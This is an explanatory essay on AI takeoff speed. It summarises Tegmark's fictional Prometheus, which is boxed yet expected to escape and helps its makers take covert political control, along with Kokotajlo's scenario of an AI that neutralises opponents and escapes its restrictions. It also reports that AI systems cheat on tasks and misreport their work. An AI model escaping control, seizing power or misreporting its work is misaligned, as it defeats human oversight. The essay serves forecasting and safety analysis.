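# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and the picture of a superintelligence sealed in a bunker

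## Two pictures of what follows human-level AI

An AI takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI can do nearly all the mental work a skilled person can do, such as writing software or drafting a contract. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Researchers disagree about how long a takeoff would last and what the rest of the world would look like during it.

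Two pictures recur in the disagreement over fast and slow takeoff. In the bunker picture, a single machine improves itself in a guarded facility and invents new technology there, while life outside carries on as before. In the gradual picture, many developers sell increasingly powerful systems for years, and by the time one of these systems reaches human level, weaker AI has already changed how people work and how firms earn money.

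Authors usually sort takeoffs by speed, though they measure it in different ways. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, measure the time from the first AI near human level to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They also allow a different end point, when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff of days, weeks or months fast, and one of years or decades slow. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, uses the terms "hard" and "soft" instead. In Bess's soft takeoff, machines never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. This is a stronger condition than slowness, because a machine could improve itself repeatedly and still need years if each round took long enough. A workable definition is that a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, while a slow one lasts several years or more and has large economic effects before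 it ends.

Much also depends on compute, the computing hardware and time that developers use to train, test and run AI systems.

### Good's argument of 1965

The classic argument for an abrupt takeoff comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the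 last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good spent most of the paper on a theory of how brains handle meaning, which he thought a designer would need. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

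Good does not specify how long a round of redesign takes, how many such machines there are, or who knows about them. His machine already far surpasses everyone when the argument starts, so it would now be called a superintelligence, and the takeoff is over. A description of the takeoff itself has to start the loop earlier, with a machine about as good as people at AI research, or somewhat worse but much faster. It is disputed whether a loop that starts there would keep running.

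### The tale of the Omega Team

MIT professor Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with "The Tale of the Omega Team", a fictional story in which the loop starts earlier. It is the clearest written example of the bunker picture, and Nautilus reprinted it in slightly shortened form as *The Last Invention of Man*.

The Omegas, a small team inside an AI company, have built a machine called Prometheus that is poor at many things, including social skills, but very good at programming AI systems. They chose that skill because they accept Good's argument. Their colleagues, who sell narrow AI (systems that each do one kind of task), think the Omegas are dreamers, decades away from general AI. Prometheus runs on a custom-built cluster in an access-controlled room with no Internet connection. It learns from a local copy of much of the web, and its only output is a stream of messages and documents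 to a computer the team controls.

Programs that Prometheus writes for use outside the room run in a second enclosure, a virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer) nicknamed Pandora's Box. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The box then erases its whole memory and reinstalls the program, so the program cannot learn from one job to the next. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, Impett notes that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape sooner or later despite such measures.

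The Omega team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a corporate retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI but vastly faster, and it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to finish an energy drink. By ten it has redesigned itself once, but version 2.0 is still below human level. At two in the afternoon, version 5.0 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks. By Sunday morning Prometheus can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, and that night the team watches the first film it has made.

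The Omegas start making money on the first night through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Version 10.0 can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. The Omegas rent cloud computers from Amazon, run small task programs on them under thousands of invented names, and earn more than $2 for every $1 of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money can double three times a day. The growth stops at about $1 million a day, because a larger sum would attract attention.

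The team decides to make animated films and series next, which carry no risk of letting Prometheus escape. Computer games had seemed the obvious choice, but a security specialist persuaded the others that Prometheus might escape through one, because a game needs full access to the player's hardware and cannot run inside Pandora's Box. Their streaming site opens the following Friday, takes in $10 million a day within a month, and passes $100 million a day after three months.

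The Omegas refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly, so its inventions leave the room as written research reports. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers at several sites and tell them that colleagues at the other sites wrote the reports. The reports describe new physical effects and manufacturing techniques. Prometheus orders them so that people can quickly understand and build each tool, then use it to make the next. Within two years the engineers are producing the best computer hardware in history, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus alone. Other inventions go on sale through apparently unrelated firms: a South Korean battery that charges in under a minute, a Finnish solar panel with twice the efficiency of its best competitors, and a German wire that superconducts at room temperature.

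Outsiders notice the boom but don't know its source. Some commentators suspect that the media company has strong AI, and the Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign and a staff of real screenwriters who know nothing of Prometheus. Investors find that trading programs that used to beat the market no longer work. The people building the team's new data centres think the sites are ordinary cloud facilities. About two years after the launch, the Omegas start using their news channels for political persuasion. Parties they favour win election after election, and an international charity they control gradually takes over the work of governments.

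### Four claims in one picture

The bunker picture combines four claims, and Tegmark relies on all of them.

1. The jump is quick. Prometheus goes from slightly worse than its makers to far better at programming AI in five hours, and learns to read, write and make films over the same weekend. No redesign fails, and no round takes longer because the easy gains have run out.
2. One project is alone and far ahead. The Omegas' sudden success is a public hint that their methods exist, yet in more than two years no rival reproduces them.
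3. The project can do its inventing inside. Prometheus has a copy of the web and no laboratory, but the new physical effects in its reports turn out to be real when engineers test them. Tegmark grants that ordinary research takes years of trial and error, and then removes the difficulty by giving Prometheus the next steps in advance. Even so, people outside the room do all the testing and building.
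4. The outside world is still little changed. On launch day companies still pay people to transcribe recordings, and AI on the market is narrow. This holds only at the start, since within a few years robots replace most workers in fields from mining to retail.

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the first two in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for a sudden jump of this kind). He pointed out that no other team on Earth is remotely close in the story. He also traced the speed to a belief that some simple, undiscovered design would let a computer first become more intelligent in general and then pick up particular skills, with little data or hardware. Hanson objected that people do not learn that way. He argued that students mostly acquire specific skills and transfer them badly, even from a lecture to a slightly different exam question.

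Tegmark's story moves more slowly than Hanson's summary of it, in which the Omegas take over the news media and then the world within months. Prometheus rewrites its own software in hours, but better hardware takes up to two years, and the elections come later still. Tegmark made the machine think very fast but left much of the work that depends on other people at a human pace. A reader who remembers only the first weekend will think the story is more extreme than it is.

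Later in the book, Tegmark distinguishes two features of such scenarios, both of which he calls controversial: a takeoff in days rather than decades, and an outcome in which one entity controls the Earth. He connects them because a takeoff lasting decades would give other companies time to catch up. Hanson agreed that a team would stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow, but he wrote on Overcoming Bias that one can infer little from this about how likely any team is to find one.

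A fast takeoff doesn't have to be secret. Suppose a company with millions of customers announces that its newest system now does the company's AI research, and then sells a stronger version every few weeks until it reaches superintelligence eight months later. That takeoff would be both fast and public. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats an intelligence explosion as a problem for the whole world, which would have to settle matters such as the rights of digital beings far faster than human institutions are designed to work. A state laboratory could also reach human-level AI as secretly as the Omegas and still have a slow takeoff, because it needs twelve years of chip-building and failed experiments to get any further.

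### The gradual picture

In the gradual picture, change begins well before human-level AI. Several developers sell systems that can do part of a skilled person's work, and each new release does a little more of it. Customers find out what the systems are good for, and their payments help fund the compute for the next release. When one developer pulls ahead, others match its product before the lead grows very large. Firms reorganise around the tools, some occupations shrink, and governments start to write rules. The first system that can do all of a skilled person's mental work then replaces one that could already do most of it, and the economy has had years to adjust.

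The Omegas' plan would go badly in such a world. Their profit on Mechanical Turk depends on being the only sellers of machine labour at human prices. If a dozen companies already offered automatic transcription, the price of a transcript would have fallen close to the cost of the compute, and no one could turn $1 into $2 by renting servers. Studios would already be making cheap animation with similar tools. An engineer who received a brilliant report from a colleague he had never met would probably assume an AI had written it. The team might still have the best system in the world, but its competitors' systems would be nearly as good.

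Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that after human-level AI arrives, commercial developers would license out copies for various uses, and that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to bring their own versions up to the same standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this a multipolar scenario, in which many actors have advanced AI and none controls the rest. They are unsure whether it would be better overall, but they see advantages in it. Something close to the existing balance of power would survive in the short term, and the world would depend less on the good behaviour of any single system, which might act docile only until it was strong enough not to.

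A gradual takeoff could still be disruptive. Several years is a short time to replace much of the world's office work, and people living through it might not find it slow. Progress could also be gradual up to human-level AI and fast afterwards. Weaker systems might remake the economy for a decade, and the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might then take six months. That jump would be quick, as the Omegas hoped, but AI would already have changed the world around it.

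The speed of takeoff affects whether people trying to prepare see small failures early. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* describes a slow takeoff in which many of the problems of controlling AI appear first in weaker, less dangerous systems, and a fast one in which the danger never looks much more obvious beforehand than it does now. Speed also affects who can respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think public alarm during a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, whereas on the Omegas' first weekend only the people in the building could correct a mistake.

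## How the speed of a takeoff is measured

Most claims about takeoff speed rest on one of three measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares how quickly the world economy doubles as AI improves. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that can do a fifth of the world's mental work to AI that can do all of it. These measures cover different periods, so two people can agree on every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast.

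### Clock time after human level

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his three ranges: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call an eight-month takeoff fast, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

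Clock time is easy to understand, but it requires a starting point. An AI system might prove new theorems years before it could manage a small office, so observers would disagree by years about when AI reached human level. Clock time also doesn't measure what happens outside the laboratory. A three-day takeoff is fast on Bostrom's scale whether it surprises everyone or follows a decade of upheaval caused by weaker AI.

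### Doublings of world output

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) measures a takeoff by world output, the total inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Christiano applies the same rule at other scales, so a slow takeoff also has an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

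For example, if output grows by 10, 20, 30 and 45% in four successive years and by 100% in the fifth, it multiplies by 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.30 × 1.45, or about 2.5, over the first four years. The four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If growth is instead 3, 3, 5 and 10% before the same year of 100%, output multiplies by only about 1.2 in the first four years, so the takeoff is fast.

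To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by an average of about 19% a year. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts recent world economic growth at about 3% a year, and the five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the fastest economic change in recorded history.

Christiano chose output because he considers it a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage. His test also bears on the bunker picture's claim that the outside world is still little changed, because if output has already doubled in four years, AI has changed a great deal outside the laboratory.

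The *Takeoff speeds report* expresses the test as ratios between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was ratios of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then slightly less than 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

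### Past doublings that broke the rule

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked whether the world economy had ever grown fast by Christiano's test. Its researchers took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they worked out how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. If output doubled in 100 years, for instance, they looked for an earlier doubling that took 400 years or less.

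They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and the researchers found no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. They were less sure of this older case because the records are sparse. At the rate it was growing just before 10,000 BC, output would have taken around 45,000 years to double. The acceleration appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

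A third case nearly broke the rule, because world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. It had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, however, so the rule held. Part of the growth after 1300 may have been recovery, because world output fell between 1100 and 1300.

The Industrial Revolution did not break the rule. Davidson calculated doubling times from a different data set, by David Roodman, and found that they fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Neither drop was as much as threefold. A fast takeoff by Christiano's measure would therefore be a sharper break than industrialisation, though the arrival of farming may be a precedent. Two cases, based on such rough estimates, are too few to show how likely another such break is.

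### The share of mental work AI can do

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures a takeoff by the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could do remotely. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as working out what has gone wrong and choosing a repair. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so a task that earned people twice as much counts twice as much.

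"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" requires enough compute for AI to replace the people who do the tasks. If AI can do half of all tasks but there are only enough chips to run one copy, Davidson does not count those tasks as automated.

Davidson admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as driverless cars might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. The end point is close to human-level AI, so the period Davidson measures ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson focused on the earlier period because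 he thought it mattered more to the disagreement over takeoff speed. He separately estimated that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down.

Davidson forecast the length of the earlier period by estimating how much more effective compute developers need to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling that efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. His best guess was that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. His fuller model, in which AI does a growing share of the research, gave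 about five years with his best-guess inputs and a median of about three years across 10,000 runs with varied inputs.

Davidson then adjusted the results by judgement. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump, and lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general to allow for practical delays. The table gives the probabilities he reached in 2023.

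| Chance that takeoff is no longer than the time shown | All cognitive tasks in the economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

The median rises from three years to five when takeoff is measured by AI research tasks instead of tasks across the whole economy. Davidson thinks AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but the research measurement gives a longer takeoff because it starts earlier. AI reaches 20% of research tasks while people still do most of the research and progress is comparatively slow. By the time AI can automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already do 40% of research tasks, and each improvement helps to produce the next. The economy-wide measurement therefore leaves out much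 of the slow period. It also ends later, but progress is so quick by then that this adds little time.

Davidson made these forecasts when estimates of the market for AI ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and he inferred that AI could then readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He described his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

### The same takeoff under each measure

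A takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by another. Suppose AI becomes able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and takes seven more years to reach 100%. During those years, licensing rules and cautious customers keep most AI out of use, so output grows by 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% in the last four years. Superintelligence follows five months later, the barriers collapse, and output doubles within a year.

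This takeoff took seven years by Davidson's measure, more than twice his median. It was fast by Christiano's test, because output grew by only about a fifth in the four years before it began to double. Bostrom would look only at the last five months and call it moderate. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is about what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, which is about what AI has changed. The two differ in this case. Slow adoption can stretch an impact takeoff over decades after a quick capabilities takeoff. Davidson thought impact was probably more important but harder to forecast, because it depends on regulation and physical equipment as well as on AI.

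Besides rules and caution, AI's small initial share of the economy can make gradual progress look abrupt in output figures. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes total output. By the time it is large enough to have a noticeable effect, it may be about to overtake the rest.

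A reply to the post, evidently by Christiano since its writer treats the four-year test as his own, used a simple calculation to show where the line between fast and slow takeoff falls. The calculation assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1 unit, while AI output triples every year. When AI output also reaches 1, the total is 2. A year later AI output is 3 and the total is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1. Output therefore doubled over four years before it doubled in one, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

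If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling of total output begins sooner, when AI output is half of human output. Ignoring ordinary growth, total output has grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Under these assumptions, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is near a yearly tripling of AI output.

In a real economy, people and AI may produce more together than separately, which would make the rise in output more gradual. AI companies may also put much of their AI labour back into AI research, which would make it steeper. The reply's writer had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but nearly all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary. He added that the result would probably depend on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. The label is not very informative near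 the boundary, because a takeoff just on the fast side would look much like one just on the slow side.

### Speed, continuity and date of arrival

A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Davidson, in his summary for Open Philanthropy, set the bar at more than ten years and tentatively gave about a 6% chance to such a jump near human level. His simulations contain no such jumps, yet more than a tenth of them go from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

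A discontinuity can also be followed by a slow takeoff. For example, a new training method might raise the share of cognitive tasks AI can do from 5% to 30% in a month, but developers might then need twelve years to reach 100%.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one plots. In a discussion of Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier it had almost been able to do so, and earlier experiments had produced little net power, so usefulness jumped even though the engineering was gradual. Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, thinks people will be able to look back and find forerunners of any powerful AI, but that this will not show that the forerunners had comparable effects.

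Speed is also separate from the date of arrival. A takeoff that starts in 2028 could last ten years, and one that starts in 2060 could last a week. The two are still related, in two opposing ways. If human-level AI is easier to build than expected, it tends to arrive sooner and the takeoff tends to be faster, because the gap between weaker systems and human-level AI is smaller. When Davidson lowered the training compute required in his model by a factor of about 100,000, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. But if the difficulty stays the same, a slower takeoff brings human-level AI sooner, because useful weaker systems appear earlier and speed up the remaining research.

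### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. "Sooner" makes sense if the date of superintelligence is held fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 in both a slow and a fast world, AI might start to transform the economy in 2037 in the slow world, while little might happen until late 2044 in the fast one. By 2040, AI would have changed life far more in the slow world.

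Yudkowsky called this wording disingenuous in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He argued that the date of superintelligence depends on how one thinks AI will improve, so it can't be treated as fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect large effects to be further in the future. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might expect superintelligence in 2032, well before the slow world in the example changes at all. Christiano's description holds only when both sides agree on the date of superintelligence, and they often don't.

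Others object that "slow" sounds reassuring. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer because, in the scenario people meant by it, AI could go from covering 20% of human jobs to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year (*Davidson on takeoff speeds*). Three years is near the lower limit for a slow takeoff.

### Whether output is the right thing to watch

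Daniel Kokotajlo rejects economic output as a measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people who want to reduce the risks of AI should watch for the point at which they lose most of their ability to do so. This point of no return might come years before economic growth accelerates.

His argument depends on the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability having an effect. Faster growth requires certain AI abilities, plus time for firms to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. A point of no return also requires certain abilities and time, but the abilities need not be the same, and there is no particular reason for the delays to match. For example, AI must be cheaper than people before it can take over ordinary jobs across the economy. A single brilliant system that costs a million dollars a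 day would be useless for that, but it might be worth the price to a political faction. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so that output stayed flat while military power shifted.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already very hard for others to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He also says his arguments are not conclusive and the point of no return could come after growth accelerates.

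He describes a case in which Christiano's test would be misleading. A government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly. But it is too expensive to transform the economy at first, and it needs time to obtain more compute and escape its restrictions. Economic output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff counts as slow even though the point of no return came early.

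Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures have given people a chance to learn
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are worried about the risk
- progress is spread over many projects
- new technologies have already made the world strange

These conditions describe much of the difference between the gradual picture and the bunker picture, but nobody can tell from public statistics whether they hold. Kokotajlo accepts that his definition is less precise than Christiano's. Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return.

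Yudkowsky objects to the test for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he expects world output to stay on its usual trend until AI abruptly kills everyone, so his scenario has no period of very rapid economic growth for anyone to observe. He is willing to call this a fast takeoff if turning the solar system into something else within days counts as a doubling of output.

Davidson uses both kinds of measure and puts more weight on capabilities. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives physical bottlenecks as one reason. No amount of thinking can replace all the materials and equipment needed to build a house, so going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might not come close to doubling output. His other reason is that economic figures lag behind capabilities. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he compared the date when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year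 to world output with the date when AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. He expected the gap between them to be many years shorter than his model predicted, and thought it plausible that the dangerous AI would come first.

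## The case that AI research could speed itself up

Davidson thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. The main argument for so quick a step adapts Good's idea of machines designing better machines, but starts with AI that is only about as good as its makers. It has three premises:

1. AI comes to do the work of AI research.
2. Developers run many copies of it, which makes the research workforce far larger.
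3. This workforce improves AI faster than further improvements become harder to find.

If all three hold, each improvement enlarges the workforce that produces the next one, and progress accelerates. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, all the gains come from better algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. A software intelligence explosion would also fit the bunker picture, because it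 needs no new factories that outsiders might notice.

### How much AI research AI already does

Most of the figures come from AI companies measuring themselves. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

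*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the second set of figures. Anthropic's staff sorted the company's research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks AI has yet to automate.

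The share of tasks AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of staff time and AI completely takes over 26 of them. The staff can then finish in 74 hours, which makes them about 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if they also have to check the AI's work. The share of code AI writes is even harder to interpret, since writing code is only one part of research.

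OpenAI reported that almost every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reported something similar for work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement measures how much time AI saves.

AI has also produced some research results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%. According to Chan and colleagues, another system generated its own research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted the paper for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they did. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's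 debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The best systems can now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues extend this trend and tentatively conclude that AI could complete projects of several months by mid-2028. They also think the possibility of full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more cautious. It says the company has not yet reached the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help, and that reaching it is not inevitable.

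### A workforce of copies

A developer can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimated how many expert researchers such copies could replace. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word or part of one) a day. In a test of AI research skills, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Because the number of tokens per day of work is so uncertain, they give a range from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

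The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much for a day's work, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than any AI company employs. Serving customers and running experiments would also use some of the chips.

More researchers also can't always make up for less ability. Tadepalli points out that in the usual economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. The premise is therefore much more convincing for copies of an AI that matches the best researchers than for copies of one that writes good code but chooses poor experiments.

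### When the loop accelerates

The third premise is a race between a growing workforce and increasingly difficult discoveries. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to describe it:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, meaning the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute, and E is research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries become harder as A rises, and λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

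With a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

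For example, if r is 1.5, doubling total effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the workforce also becomes 2.8 times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last, but 2.8 times as many workers finish it in less time. If r is 0.7, the workforce becomes only 1.6 times as large while the work still doubles, so the next doubling takes longer.

When added researchers do not duplicate each other's work, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.79 at r = 1.5 and 1.35 at r = 0.7. The table shows the total time needed if the first doubling takes six months.

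| Doublings of software efficiency | Total gain | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 15 months | 18 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 months | 30 months | 59 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 26 months | 60 months | 321 months |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first year. Ten doublings take a little over two years at r = 1.5 and almost 27 years at r = 0.7. Progress at r = 0.7 never stops, but it slows despite automation.

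At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to only 29 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient in under two and a half years, which is impossible because a chip can perform only so many operations a second and any useful task requires some minimum number. As software approaches such limits, further gains must become harder to find, and r must fall below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but nobody knows how many doublings are possible before then. If only three are possible, the acceleration ends after 15 months with an eightfold gain.

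### Estimates of r

Nobody has been able to measure r under full automation, so researchers estimate it from past progress by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at this level and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years.

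Their supplement shows how they reached this result. They averaged the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long developers' efficiency in using training compute has recently taken to double. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

A value of 1.40 for λ means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and the same r, each doubling of efficiency takes about 82% as long as the last, and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That speed-up is still large, but it requires twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold gain in efficiency on the same chips, compared with nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, when λ is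 1.40.

The calculation may also underestimate how fast progress would be, because it starts from today's pace. Replacing thousands of researchers with millions of AI copies could speed up progress immediately, before the feedback loop accelerates it further.

The data are too weak to establish that r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. Tadepalli lists a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs have a long record of measured progress, but they are much narrower than the AI systems in question.

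Chan and colleagues describe several ways the estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, so the result depends on which papers are counted as part of the field. Compute also grew rapidly during the period they studied, and some advances work well only at large scale, including the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. If researchers credit software with gains that depended on more compute, their estimate of r will be too high for a period when compute is fixed.

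Other problems could make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they count a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones cannot, gains in capability may matter more than the estimates reflect.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to come up with them. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run an experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this objection from the research group Epoch, which argued that if research needs both ideas and experiments, a software-driven acceleration can last only until compute runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research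 depends on having both.

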